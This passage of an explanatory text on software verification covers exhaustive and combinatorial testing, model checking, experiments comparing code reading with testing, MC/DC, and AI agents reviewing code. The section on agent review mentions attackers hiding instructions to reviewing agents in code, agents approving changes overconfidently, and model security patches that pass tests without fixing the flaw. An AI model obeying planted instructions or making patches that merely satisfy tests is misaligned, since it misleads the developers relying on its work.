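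Even a function of one argument can have a hidden second input, the rounding mode, which sets whether the processor rounds results to the nearest representable number, up, down or towards zero. AMD's tanh function was correct on all 4.3 billion inputs with rounding to nearest, but with rounding towards zero it returned exactly 1 for an input where the right answer is the largest representable number below 1.

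Park, Kim and Nagarakatte (2025) therefore treated the rounding mode as part of the input in *RLibm-MultiRound*. They wrote 24 implementations of 12 functions and ran each on all 32-bit numbers in all four modes, about 17 billion runs per implementation, as well as on every number in the shorter formats down to 10 bits. All the answers were right. Their project's older library was also right on every input when it switched the processor to round-to-nearest before each call. When they disabled that switch, about 100 inputs gave wrong answers. A sample of 46,000 uniformly random inputs, enough to support a 10⁻⁴ claim, would have had roughly a one in a thousand chance of including any of them.

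Exhaustive search has also reached 64-bit numbers, for one function at a time. In *Computing hard-to-round cases of sin, cos, tan in double precision*, Lefèvre, Ly and Zimmermann looked for inputs whose sine lies so close to the boundary between two roundings that a library needs extra precision to round it correctly. The search had to cover 1,014 ranges, each running from one power of two to the next and containing 4.5 × 10¹⁵ numbers. Within each range, they picked out numbers spaced so that each falls at almost the same point in the sine's cycle as the one before. The sine then changes slowly and smoothly from one to the next, so three additions per number rule out nearly all of them. Only the remaining candidates go to the arbitrary-precision library MPFR, which takes about 10,000 processor cycles per number in the higher ranges. A 256-core machine finishes a range in under four hours,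 and 16 such machines finish the whole search in under two weeks.

The result was a list of about a million hard inputs, which developers can use to test any library. An unofficial copy of MathLib, a library advertised as correctly rounded, failed on two of the hard inputs for sine and 54 for cosine. Testing the list covers failures caused by too little precision, but it can miss errors that testing every input would catch, such as a wrong table entry that affects only easy inputs.

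Exhaustive searches can also miss cases. An earlier search with different software missed three hard inputs for sine because one of the three researchers used the software incorrectly. Another user, Toru Koizumi, noticed the omission. The new search repeated a range that the earlier one had covered for tangent and found 1,035 hard inputs instead of 1,034.

### Combinations of a few settings

Many programs have a large number of settings with only a few values each. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019), an Austrian security institute, gives the example of 34 on-off switches, which have 2³⁴ or about 17 billion combinations. If no failure depends on more than three switches at once, 33 well-chosen tests can cover every combination of settings that could cause one. If no failure depends on more than four, 85 tests are enough.

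A few tests can cover every three-way combination of ten on-off options because each test sets all ten options and so covers one combination for every group of three. There are 120 such groups with eight possible settings each, which makes 960 settings to cover, and each test covers 120 of them. Eight tests would be enough if they never overlapped, and in practice 13 are enough. Such a set of tests is called a *covering array*. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* defines it as a table of tests in which any t columns contain every combination of values at least once, and notes that tools settle for nearly optimal tables because finding the smallest is computationally very hard. If each option has v values, a covering array needs at least vᵗ tests, so covering six-way combinations of options with ten values each takes at least a million.

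The case for this method comes from failure records. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, argue that if every fault in a system can be triggered by some combination of n or fewer parameters, testing all such combinations is effectively as good as exhaustive testing. They add that the parameters must have a small set of discrete values and that the software's behaviour must not depend on complex sequences of events.

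The US standards institute NIST has collected data for years on how many variables it takes to trigger a software failure. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, failures in medical device software involved one to four variables, and none of the thousands of failure reports from various kinds of software involved more than six. One recalled ventilator could fail through a combination of two, an altitude setting of zero and a flow below 2.2 litres a minute. For a web server, LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value triggered about 40% of failures, another 30% took two values, and almost 90% took three or fewer. Nearly all of the faults behind these figures arose naturally, but NIST notes that researchers planted the faults in its study of an aircraft collision-avoidance program.

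The pattern is real, but it gives less support for relying on six-way testing in safety-critical software than it seems to. A failure that needs seven particular conditions at once is usually rare, so people will report few such failures even if the software has many. According to Kuhn's 2012 slides, which NASA published, failures in software with hundreds of millions of users seem to involve more conditions than failures in software with a few dozen users, perhaps because users and testers find the simple ones first. The slides conclude that more empirical work is needed. Six-way coverage may remove the faults that matter to most users and still leave one that causes failures too often for a 10⁻⁴ claim.

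The reactor example shows how the premise can fail. Suppose engineers test the averaging program with each of the four sensors at either 150 or 165 bar. Five tests cover every pair of settings. One test sets all four sensors low, and each of the others sets a different single sensor low. With three sensors at 165 the average is 161.25, so the program correctly trips. It also correctly does not trip when all four are low, so the faulty program passes all five tests.

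Covering every group of three sensors takes eight tests, which can be chosen in two ways. One set has either one or three sensors high, and the faulty program also passes that set. The other set includes the six cases with two sensors high, and the program fails all six. Whether three-way testing finds the fault depends on which set the tool generates, because the failure depends on all four sensors at once. This kind of case is not unusual, since voting logic is common in protection systems. Running all 16 combinations solves the problem here.

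### All small structures

Some inputs are structures, such as lists, trees or networks, which can be of any size. The *small-scope hypothesis*, associated with the computer scientist Daniel Jackson, is that most faults show up on some small structure. If so, testing a program on every structure up to a modest size is better than testing it on a few large ones. For example, a program that deletes an item from a tree is most likely to go wrong when the item is the root, is the last one left, or has exactly one branch below it, and all of these cases occur in trees of four items or fewer.

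The difficulty is generating each valid structure exactly once. In a binary tree, each item links to at most two others. Describing a tree of eight items takes 17 links, each of which can point to any item or to nothing, so there are 9¹⁷, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁶, ways to fill them in. Nearly all of these are invalid, for example because they contain loops, and many of the rest are the same tree with its items renamed, which leaves only 1,430 different trees.

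Korat, a tool for Java programs that Boyapati, Khurshid and Marinov presented in 2002, generates every valid data structure up to a given size without trying every combination of links. The tester supplies the size limit and a routine that accepts valid structures and rejects the others. Korat runs the routine on a candidate and records which links the routine reads before rejecting it. Changing the other links cannot change the result, so Korat skips all the candidates that differ only in those links. It also generates only one version of structures that are identical apart from the names of their items.

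Sullivan and colleagues tried this kind of testing in 2004 on Galileo, a program that calculates a system's reliability from a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to make the system fail. They first translated Galileo's input rules directly into a generator, but it never produced trees of a useful size. They then split the rules in two, generated every abstract tree from one part, and filled in the details from the other. The resulting tests exposed faults in Galileo, its formal specification and the oracle. This supports the hypothesis for one complex program, but suggests that people must do substantial design work before a computer can generate the tests.

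The hypothesis fails for faults that appear only above a certain size. If a program has room for 100 alarms and mishandles the 101st, testing every list of up to ten alarms will miss the fault. Daniels and Tudor's 16-bit counter, which overflows after 65,535 runs, is another example. Engineers can often find such limits by reading the code. They can then test just below and above each limit, or build a version with the limit lowered to four so that small tests reach it.

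### Every reachable state

Long input sequences are less of a problem when a program stores little information between cycles. Suppose the logic trips when at least two sensors read high in three consecutive cycles, and stays tripped until an operator presses a reset button. It needs only four states: zero, one or two such cycles counted, or already tripped. In each cycle it receives one of 32 inputs, because there are 16 combinations of sensor readings and the button is either pressed or not. There are about 10³⁰ different sequences of 20 cycles, but only 4 × 32 = 128 pairs of a state and an input. If the program produces the right output and moves to the right state for all 128 pairs, it works correctly for sequences of any length.

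*Model checking* automates this idea. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey of the verification tool of that name, describes it as exhaustive exploration of the states a finite system can reach. The checker starts from the initial state, applies every possible input and records each new state that results. It then does the same from each new state. In every state it tests the required property, for example that the logic is never untripped after three bad cycles. When no new states appear, it has covered all possible behaviour. If it finds a violation, it can show the sequence of inputs that leads there.

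The number of states grows very quickly, a problem called *state-space explosion*. Twenty independent copies of the four-state logic have 4²⁰, or about a trillion, joint states. A 32-bit timer multiplies the count by up to 4.3 billion, and a program with 1,000 bytes of memory could have as many as 10²⁴⁰⁸ states. Engineers therefore usually check a simplified model, in which pressures are "high" or "normal" and timers have a few values. The result then depends on whether the model matches the code. The checker cannot find a fault in the routine that converts a sensor's voltage into a pressure, because that routine is outside the model.

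### Solving instead of running

When there are too many inputs to test one by one, another option is to reason about them all together. *Bounded model checking*, introduced in 1999, does this for program runs up to a fixed length. Its steps are easiest to follow on the averaging program.

The checker treats the four readings as unknowns a, b, c and d. It translates the program into a formula in which the program trips if a + b + c + d is more than 640 (four times 160). It then adds the condition the engineers want to rule out, that at least two readings are above 160 and the program does not trip. The checker passes both to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. The solver might return 165, 165, 150 and 150, which the engineers can run as a failing test case.

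If the code contained the correct voting rule, the solver would prove that no values satisfy the formula. This is equivalent to running all 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations and seeing no failure, so the method can fairly be called exhaustive testing done symbolically. The solver rules out large groups of combinations at a time, such as every case in which fewer than two readings exceed 160, instead of trying them one by one.

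The formula must have a definite length, so the checker *unrolls* each loop by writing out its body k times. The result then holds only for runs that repeat the loop at most k times. *K-induction* can sometimes remove this limit by showing that the property holds for the first k steps, and that whenever it holds for k steps in a row, it also holds for the next. Together these two results cover runs of any length, as the 128 pairs did for the trip logic.

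The solver is not guaranteed to finish. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Hard formulas can also exhaust a computer's memory. Engineers usually divide large programs and check one piece at a time.

### A trial on known defects

Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, measured how well this works on real code. They studied *memory safety*, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. Violations can crash a device or let an attacker take it over. From public vulnerability records, they chose 89 known defects in four operating systems for small embedded devices (FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT). The defects were in 73 functional units, each consisting of a function and some of the functions it calls. One researcher put the defects back into the code, mostly by removing the checks that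 had fixed them. Others, who did not know what the defects were, wrote a *unit proof* for each unit, which is a short piece of code, 20 lines on average, that calls the function with unknown inputs and lists the assumptions about them.

They followed a fixed procedure, starting with every loop unrolled once and raising the limit only where some lines had not run. When the checker reported a violation, they asked whether something outside the unit had caused it, such as a caller that might pass an invalid pointer. If so, they added an assumption that ruled out that cause and judged whether the rest of the system could break the assumption. They stopped once the checker had covered every reachable line and they had explained every violation or fixed it as a real bug.

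The proofs exposed 66 of the 89 defects, or 74%. They exposed another eight when the researchers raised the limits or included more source files. The proofs also found 19 defects that nobody had reported, most of them reads beyond the end of a block of memory. None of the 19 was in FreeRTOS, probably because its engineers had already checked those functions in the same way.

Five of the eight defects missed without extra help depended on size, and four of them were in code that copies text into a fixed space. The copying loop runs all its lines on the first pass, so the rule about uncovered lines gave no reason to unroll it further, even though the overflow needs many passes. One defect required text of 32 characters when the limit was 20. These size-dependent defects are direct counterexamples to the small-scope hypothesis, but they don't refute it, since 63% of the loops that needed a custom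 limit needed only two or three passes.

The checker missed 15 defects, ten of them because it ran out of memory. Two involved a standard text function that it does not support, and one could occur only when a timer fired, which it does not support either. It missed another because the code had changed too much since the defect, and the researchers could not explain why it missed the last.

The median proof took 72 minutes to write and 25 seconds to run, and covered 185 lines. Amusuo and colleagues calculate that an engineer could check about 1,200 lines a day at this rate. Amazon's cloud division reported 1,500 lines a month for a new engineer, or 75 a day. The estimate of 1,200 is probably optimistic for a newcomer, because it comes from the last 21 proofs, which the team wrote after practising on 52 others. It also leaves out the work of setting up each operating system. The proof writers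 knew that every function contained a defect, which may have made them more persistent.

Even a tenth of that speed would compare well with full deductive proof, which often takes person-years. But the two prove different things. Every program should be memory-safe, so proving memory safety doesn't require a specification of what the particular program does. The averaging program is memory-safe, but showing that it trips when it should requires someone to write down the voting rule correctly.

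### What a clean result leaves out

A checker can report no errors because a proof rests on a mistaken assumption. FreeRTOS engineers had already written unit proofs for eight of the functions in the study. One proof fixed the length of an incoming network packet at an invalid value, so the checker examined only 10.76% of the code. Another covered only 5.75%. Limits on loops or memory did not cause the low coverage, and a longer run would not have helped. The engineers had not used coverage to judge whether the proofs were complete. Measuring it would have revealed both problems at once.

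The oracle matters at least as much in exhaustive testing as in statistical testing. MPFR is a good oracle for mathematical functions because each input has an undisputed correct result, which MPFR calculates independently. Most control software has no independent reference, only a specification. If the specification wrongly requires the average, both a complete run and a solver will accept code that computes it.

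Exhaustive testing usually doesn't cover timing either. A function can return the right answer for every input but return it too late, and a system of several programs can fail because two of them update the same value in an unexpected order. Running a function on every input does not test such orderings, though a model checker can cover them if its model includes them. The reactor system that Chu and colleagues tested could trip earlier or later on the same reading, depending on when the reading arrived.

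Finally, the result applies only to the hardware on which the test ran. Gladman and colleagues point out that some libraries run different code on different processors. Even identical code can give different answers, because Intel and AMD processors implement certain approximate instructions differently. In double precision, four functions in Intel's library were more accurate on AMD chips than on Intel's. A manufacturer that replaces the processor in a brake controller therefore has to repeat the exhaustive test on the new one. For a 32-bit function, this takes about an hour of machine time.

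## Controlled experiments on testing and code review

Most programs are too large to test on every input, so engineers must choose among methods that each miss some faults. Controlled experiments compare these methods by having people apply different ones to the same faulty programs and comparing what they find. These experiments are usually small, and most only count the faults found, although some faults cause thousands of times more failures than others. Mathematical comparisons can account for this difference, but they depend on assumptions about where the faults are.

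### Reading code and running it

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985; journal version 1987) describes the best-known experiment. The participants were 42 computer science students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals who developed ground software for satellites and had an average of ten years' experience. They looked for 34 faults in four small programs: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list-handling routines and a database of references. Many of the faults were the original programmers' mistakes, and the researchers planted the rest.

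Each participant used three techniques, each on a different program. Code readers received the specification and the source code but could not run the program. They used *stepwise abstraction*, in which the reader describes what each small piece of code does, combines these descriptions into one of the whole program, and compares the result with the specification. Functional testers ran the program on inputs they chose from the specification, including boundary values. Structural testers wrote tests from the code until they had run every statement, and only then received the specification to check the outputs.

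| Group | Faults found per program | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 32 professionals | Reading found 1.24 more than the average of the two kinds of testing; functional testing found 1.11 more than structural | Reading found 1.49 more than testing |
| 29 students | Reading and functional testing did equally well; structural testing found 1.0 fewer | No difference |
| 13 students | No difference | No difference |

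Code reading did best among the professionals even though most of their experience was with functional testing and the programs had no comments. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, a NASA report on an experiment with the same three techniques, also concludes that code reading detects the most errors at the lowest cost.

The testers were handicapped by having to judge the outputs by eye, and they reported only 70% of the faults that their own tests had made visible. Structural testing was also weak at finding missing code, because running every statement does not reveal one that the programmer forgot to write. In 44% of cases, structural testers found none of these omissions.

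The techniques also found different kinds of faults. Reading was best at finding mismatches between parts of a program, while functional testing was best at finding cases where the program took the wrong branch. This is a reason to use both, and Basili and Selby saw their comparison as a step towards a combined strategy.

They also asked the professionals what share of the faults they thought they had found. The code readers' estimates correlated fairly well with the actual share (0.79), but the functional testers' estimates had no relationship to it. A functional tester's belief that most faults have been found is therefore poor evidence that few remain.

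Later experiments with students did not confirm the advantage of reading. When Kamsties and Lott (1995) repeated the comparison, students found about as many faults by reading as by testing but worked most efficiently with functional testing. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012) ran a similar experiment eight times at different sites. Functional testing and branch testing (running both outcomes of each decision) were equally effective, and both were more effective than code reading, whose results varied a lot from program to program.

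The most likely explanation is experience. In the original study, reading was clearly ahead only among the professionals, and the later participants were students. Branch testing is also stricter than the statement coverage that Basili and Selby used. Skilled readers seem able to match or beat hand-made tests on small programs. None of these experiments compared reading with running a million random tests on a computer and checking the answers automatically.

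### Cleanroom

In the early 1980s, IBM's Federal Systems Division relied much more heavily on reading in a method called *Cleanroom*. The name refers to keeping defects out during development instead of removing them later. Programmers write from a structured specification and check their code by reading, inspections and mathematical argument, but they may not run it. They deliver the software in stages that each add functions. An independent group then tests each stage with random inputs from the operational profile and estimates the mean time between failures. The testers add a few hand-picked cases for situations where a failure would be catastrophic.

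Reviews and statistical tests thus have separate jobs. Reviews remove faults, and the tests measure how reliable the result is.

In *Cleanroom software development* (1986; journal version 1987), Selby, Basili and Baker compared the method with a conventional one on a whole project. Fifteen student teams, nearly all with three members, each had six weeks to write an email system of about 1,500 lines. Ten teams used Cleanroom. The other five could run and debug their programs and relied mainly on functional testing.

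Every team in both groups sent its system to an independent tester several times during the project. The tester drew random cases from a profile he had built by polling eleven experienced users of a mail system, and told the team which cases had failed. Because both groups had statistical testing, the experiment compares reviewing with debugging and can't show whether statistical testing is better than another form of independent testing.

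As a group, the Cleanroom teams met the requirements more completely than the conventional teams, and six of the ten delivered at least 91% of the required functions. All ten made every delivery on schedule, compared with two of the five conventional teams. The Cleanroom teams also used less computer time. Most of the Cleanroom programmers (86%) missed running their programs to some extent, but 81% said they would use the method again.

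The evidence on reliability is weaker. The tester ran 50 random user sessions on each team's final release. Cleanroom systems passed a higher share of these tests when the researchers left out repeats of a failure they had already seen, but the difference was not statistically significant with the repeats included (p = 0.134). The figure with repeats is the better guide to the failure probability, since a user who runs into the same fault five times has had five failures. Fifty tests is also very few, because even a team that passed all of them could claim with 99% confidence only that its system failed in fewer than about 9% of sessions.

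Selby and colleagues give some reasons for caution. The Cleanroom teams came from the 1982 class and the conventional teams from the 1983 class. One conventional team was a single experienced programmer. The researchers did not record how much effort each method took, so the methods cannot be compared on cost. Still, the students who could not run their own code delivered more complete systems than those who could.

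### Random and systematic tests

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared random testing with *partition testing*, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into groups and runs at least one test from each. Structural testing is an example, because each path through the code defines a group of inputs. In their simulations, random testing was often more efficient, since random inputs take little effort to generate. They also tried random testing on real programs and found it useful. They questioned most testers' belief that carefully chosen inputs are better than random ones at finding faults.

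Weyuker and Jeng (1991) explained in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies* why neither method always wins. If a fraction θ of all inputs make the program fail, the chance that n random tests find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. With one test in each group, the chance is

1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θₙ),

where θ₁ is the fraction of failing inputs in group 1, and so on. The result depends on how the failing inputs are spread across the groups.

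Suppose a program fails on 100 of its 100,000 possible inputs. A tester divides the inputs into ten groups and runs one test from each. Ten random tests, with every input equally likely, find a failure about 1% of the time.

| How the tester divides the inputs | Chance of finding a failure with one test per group |
|---|---|
| One group of 200 inputs contains all 100 failing inputs | 50% |
| Ten groups of 10,000, with all 100 failing inputs in one of them | 1% |
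| Nine groups of 100 with no failing inputs, and one of 99,100 with all of them | 0.1% |

In the top row, the tester suspected the right part of the program and did fifty times better than chance. In the bottom row, the tester spent nine of the ten tests on a tiny, correct part and did ten times worse than chance. Weyuker and Jeng proved that partition testing is never worse than random testing if the groups are equal in size and get equal numbers of tests, but it can be almost no better, as in the middle row.

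Hamlet and Taylor (1990) reached a similar conclusion in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. They found that partition testing is more valuable than random testing only if the groups are narrowly based on expected faults and a test in them has a good chance of failing. One such group might be "two sensors stuck during a surge". They also found that engineers can conclude little from partition testing as usually practised, even if every test passes, because the tests do not follow the operational profile.

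All these comparisons count a method as successful if it finds at least one failure, and they treat each test as taking roughly the same effort, whoever chooses it. A thousand random tests take far more effort than twenty good ones if people have to check the outputs, as Basili and Selby's testers did, but they may take less if an automatic oracle does the checking.

### Which program fails less

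Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini (1998) used a better measure in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, comparing methods by how often the program fails after programmers repair every fault the tests exposed. They call tests that aim to find faults "debug testing" and tests drawn from the operational profile "operational testing".

In the simplest version of the calculation, each fault has a size q, the probability that it causes a failure on a demand in use, and a probability d that a single test exposes it. The fault survives T tests with probability (1 − d)ᵀ, so it contributes on average q(1 − d)ᵀ to the failure probability of the delivered program. In operational testing d equals q, while in debug testing d can be much larger or much smaller than q.

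Suppose the reactor trip program has two faults. The first causes a failure on one demand in 500, during slow pressure rises that testers would not consider difficult. The second causes a failure on one demand in a million, when readings are exactly at a limit. If testers look for extreme cases, each test has a 1 in 5,000 chance of exposing the first fault and a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the second.

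| Tests | Faults found on average | Average failure probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 debug | 1.17 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 operational | 0.87 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 debug | 1.86 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 operational | 1.01 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 9,000 operational and 1,000 debug | 1.99 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

With 1,000 tests, debug testing finds more faults than operational testing but leaves a program that fails six times as often. With 10,000 tests, debug testing finds nearly twice as many faults but leaves a program that fails more than 250 times as often. The operational tests almost always find the frequent fault but hardly ever find the rare one. Replacing a tenth of the operational tests with debug tests makes the final program about 150 times more reliable.

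The numbers are invented, and debug testing would do better with some other values. If the testers' chance of exposing the frequent fault were 1 in 500, debug testing would do as well as operational testing on that fault and far better on the rare one. Frankl and colleagues show special cases in which each kind of testing is better and conclude that there is no simple answer.

They also warn that average reliability can mislead. In the example, the frequent fault has an 82% chance of surviving 1,000 debug tests. If it survives, the program fails on one demand in 500; otherwise, it hardly ever fails. The average failure probability of 1.6 × 10⁻³ describes neither case, and engineers cannot tell from debug testing which one they have. Operational tests provide evidence about this as they run.

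### Coverage and MC/DC

DO-178, a standard that aviation regulators accept, requires systematic testing that achieves *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) for software whose failure could be catastrophic. A *decision* is an expression that determines what the program does next, and the *conditions* are its true-or-false parts. The tests must make every decision and every condition both true and false, and must show that each condition can change the decision's result on its own.

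Suppose the reactor program trips if the system is armed and either the sensors vote to trip or the operator presses a button. The decision is "armed and (vote or button)", which has three conditions. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed | Vote | Button | Trip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

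Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the system is armed, and their results differ, so arming affects the result on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the vote, and tests 3 and 4 for the button. Running every combination would take eight tests instead of four, and the gap grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with 20 different conditions has about a million combinations, but MC/DC typically needs about 21 tests.

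Suppose the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", so the program trips only if it is armed, the sensors vote to trip and the operator presses the button. Branch coverage needs only two tests, which could be one with all three conditions true and one with only "armed" false. The program would pass both. MC/DC also requires a test in which only the vote is false. The program should trip in that test because the operator has pressed the button, but it does not, so the test exposes the fault.

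MC/DC helps much less when code is missing. If the programmer forgot the button, the decision has only two conditions, and MC/DC does not require any test of the button. It also adds nothing for the averaging program, whose decision "average above 160" is a single condition.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tested the attitude control software of a scientific satellite. They compared functional tests with the same tests plus the extra ones needed for MC/DC. The extra tests found errors that the functional tests had missed, which is good evidence that functional tests leave gaps that coverage can reveal. But the study covered only one program, and it does not show what the engineers would have found if they had spent the same extra effort on reviews, random tests or more functional tests.

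In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 test suites (sets of tests) for five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines by drawing tests at random from those the developers had written. They measured each suite's effectiveness with *mutation testing*, in which a tool makes many small changes to the program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and counts how many the tests detect.

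Larger suites covered more code and detected more of the changes, but among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detection was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than simple ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find undertested parts of a program, but not as a quality target. Similarly, Basili and Selby found no relationship between the share of statements each tester ran, which averaged 97%, and the number of faults found.

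Neither study directly tests the avionics rule. The Java suites were random selections from existing tests, whereas avionics engineers write tests from the requirements and then use coverage to see what they missed. Artificial changes may also differ from real faults. The studies do, however, undermine the idea that high coverage alone shows that testing has been effective.

MC/DC is expensive, partly because engineers have to work out how to reach every awkward combination of conditions. Daniel Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, calls it extremely costly and says that studies have yet to substantiate its benefits. The real benefit on HETE-2 suggests this is a little harsh, but he seems right that nobody has shown MC/DC to be worth the money compared with the alternatives. Automation did not easily solve the problem either. Jackson mentions a tool that generated tests by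 solving for inputs that would reach untested branches, but on one software component it reached only 36% of them.

### What everyday review finds

Basili and Selby's readers had a specification, a whole program and one task, to find faults. Programmers today usually review a colleague's proposed change, which is smaller and less well defined. They read the altered lines and comment on them before the change becomes part of the product.

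Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft. According to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), they found that programmers mainly hope reviews will catch defects, but most comments concern style, small improvements and questions about what the author meant. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), another Microsoft study, reports that only about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect. Both studies describe reviews as useful for spreading knowledge of the code and keeping it easy to maintain.

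The title exaggerates, since 15% of a very large number of comments is still a lot of possible defects. The findings don't contradict the earlier experiments, because a reviewer who sees a few changed lines and has no specification can't do stepwise abstraction. But they do mean that a safety engineer should not apply results from formal inspections to ordinary review, where a colleague's recorded approval is weak evidence that a change is correct.

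### Replacing human reviewers with agents

Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues that most human review should end. He thinks *coding agents*, language models that can read files, run tests and edit code by themselves, can now do everything reviewers do, faster and at lower cost. He cites evidence that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their time on review, and that agents' comments on code can be as good as those of trained reviewers. He also argues that having agents write code and people check it is the worst arrangement, because agents produce plausible code faster than people can read it and reviewers end up approving whatever passes the tests.

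Some companies already work in roughly the way he recommends. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that the AI company Anthropic's Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. The share undone is a better measure than comment quality because it reflects what happened after the review, but it only includes faults that somebody noticed.

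The main objection is that the writer and the reviewer may share blind spots, just as a second team may repeat the first team's mistake of averaging the sensor readings. Monperrus raises this objection himself and suggests using several independent agents, possibly built on different models, and specialised reviewers for security. The blogger paddo logged 51 cases in which a different model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and in 29 of them it found a serious bug. These are one developer's logs, and a second pass by Claude might have caught some of the same bugs.

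An attacker can also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code it reads, and Monperrus accepts that nobody has a complete defence. An agent may approve a change when a person would have admitted to being unsure. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found that two leading models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rarely repaired six difficult security flaws completely. Some repairs passed the tests without removing the cause, which is the sort of code a reviewer has to catch. These models are no longer the newest, so the failure rate may have changed.

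Monperrus's argument is weaker for safety-critical software than his title suggests. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code in which a named person must be accountable. These exceptions cover most of the software in an aircraft or a reactor protection system. Agents could still review this code in addition to people, and if the two miss different faults, together they will find more than either would alone.

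### Four ways of finding logic bugs

The most recent comparison of methods on the same programs uses AI models as participants. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns *logic bugs*, faults that make a program break one of its own rules without necessarily crashing. The averaging fault is a logic bug. Pogorelec (2026) reports the details in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*.

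Anthropic collected 21 known logic bugs from four widely used programs: nine from the database SQLite, eight from an image library, and four from two data compression programs. It gave the model the code as it stood before the repair. The model had to submit an input on which the faulty and the repaired versions behaved differently, so the repaired version acted as the oracle. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt and had three attempts per bug with each of four methods:

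- In *agentic code review*, the model reads the source code, forms guesses about what might be wrong and tests them.
- In an *informal correctness proof*, it tries to show by ordinary reasoning that the code obeys its rules, and the places where the argument fails point to bugs.
- In *fuzzing*, a program runs large numbers of generated inputs, with the model's help.
- In *symbolic execution*, a solver looks for inputs that break a rule, as in bounded model checking.

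Anthropic ran each method twice, once "blind", where the model had to infer the rules from the code, and once "informed", where the researchers told it which rule to check. The results below are for Claude Mythos 5.

| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 (the model found 13 by reading the code, and the solver confirmed 2) |

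Reading won by a wide margin, as it did among Basili and Selby's professionals. Fuzzing's failure in the blind version is easy to explain, since fuzzers usually rely on crashes to detect bugs. More surprisingly, fuzzing found just one bug when the researchers had supplied the rule. The inputs that trigger these bugs may be too rare for it to find. Fuzzing does better when failures are easier to detect. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that, in a six-month comparison on Chrome's JavaScript engine, a fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and a language model found 45, with only partial overlap, and recommends using both.

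Newer models found many more of the 21 bugs in blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and the newest, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15. The bugs were public, so a model might have seen some of them in its training data, but memory cannot explain everything. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tests also found 316 other bugs, 127 of which were not already known or fixed.

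The benchmark is a limited guide to safety-critical work. It contains only bugs that somebody had already found. A method received credit for one successful input no matter how many wrong ones it submitted, whereas engineers on a real project would have to sort through the false alarms. The benchmark also does not weight bugs by how often they cause failures, so its results do not show which method would leave the program more reliable.

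Telling the model the rule made more difference than switching between the two best methods. It raised the score for code review from 11 to 20 and for informal proofs from 8 to 21. Safety-critical projects write down their rules, so they could probably expect results closer to those with the rule given. A complete and correct specification may therefore help an AI reviewer as much as several generations of better models would.

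## Fault counts and costs from real projects

Most of the experiments above used small programs, and none measured the cost of a whole development. Project records include that cost because companies log their hours, including time spent writing specifications and repeating tests after a repair. But a company almost never builds the same system twice by two methods, so readers can only compare phases within one project or compare quite different projects, and neither comparison isolates the effect of the method.

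### A helicopter-landing system

The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) is designed to show the crews of British naval vessels whether helicopters can safely take off and land. It stores the permitted conditions for each type of helicopter and operation, compares them continuously with sensor readings, and raises an alarm when conditions go outside the limits. A missing alarm could lead to the loss of an aircraft, and a false one could prevent a safe landing.

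The software company Praxis Critical Systems wrote the program under a 1991 Ministry of Defence standard that required formal methods. It developed the parts that could cause a catastrophe to SIL 4 and the rest to roughly SIL 3. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) gives the project's records of how many faults each phase found and how much work it took. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which also owned the proof tools, so they had an interest in a favourable result.

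The project took 19 person-years, and the team recorded about 330 faults. They counted only mistakes in the specification, design or code that could have reached the delivered system, not faulty test scripts or typing errors in documents. The engineers turned more than 4,000 English requirements into a specification of about 300 pages, written in English and Z, a notation based on logic and set theory. The final program had 27,000 lines of code in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada, and 74,000 lines of annotations for the checking tools.

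The team did two kinds of proof, at different stages.

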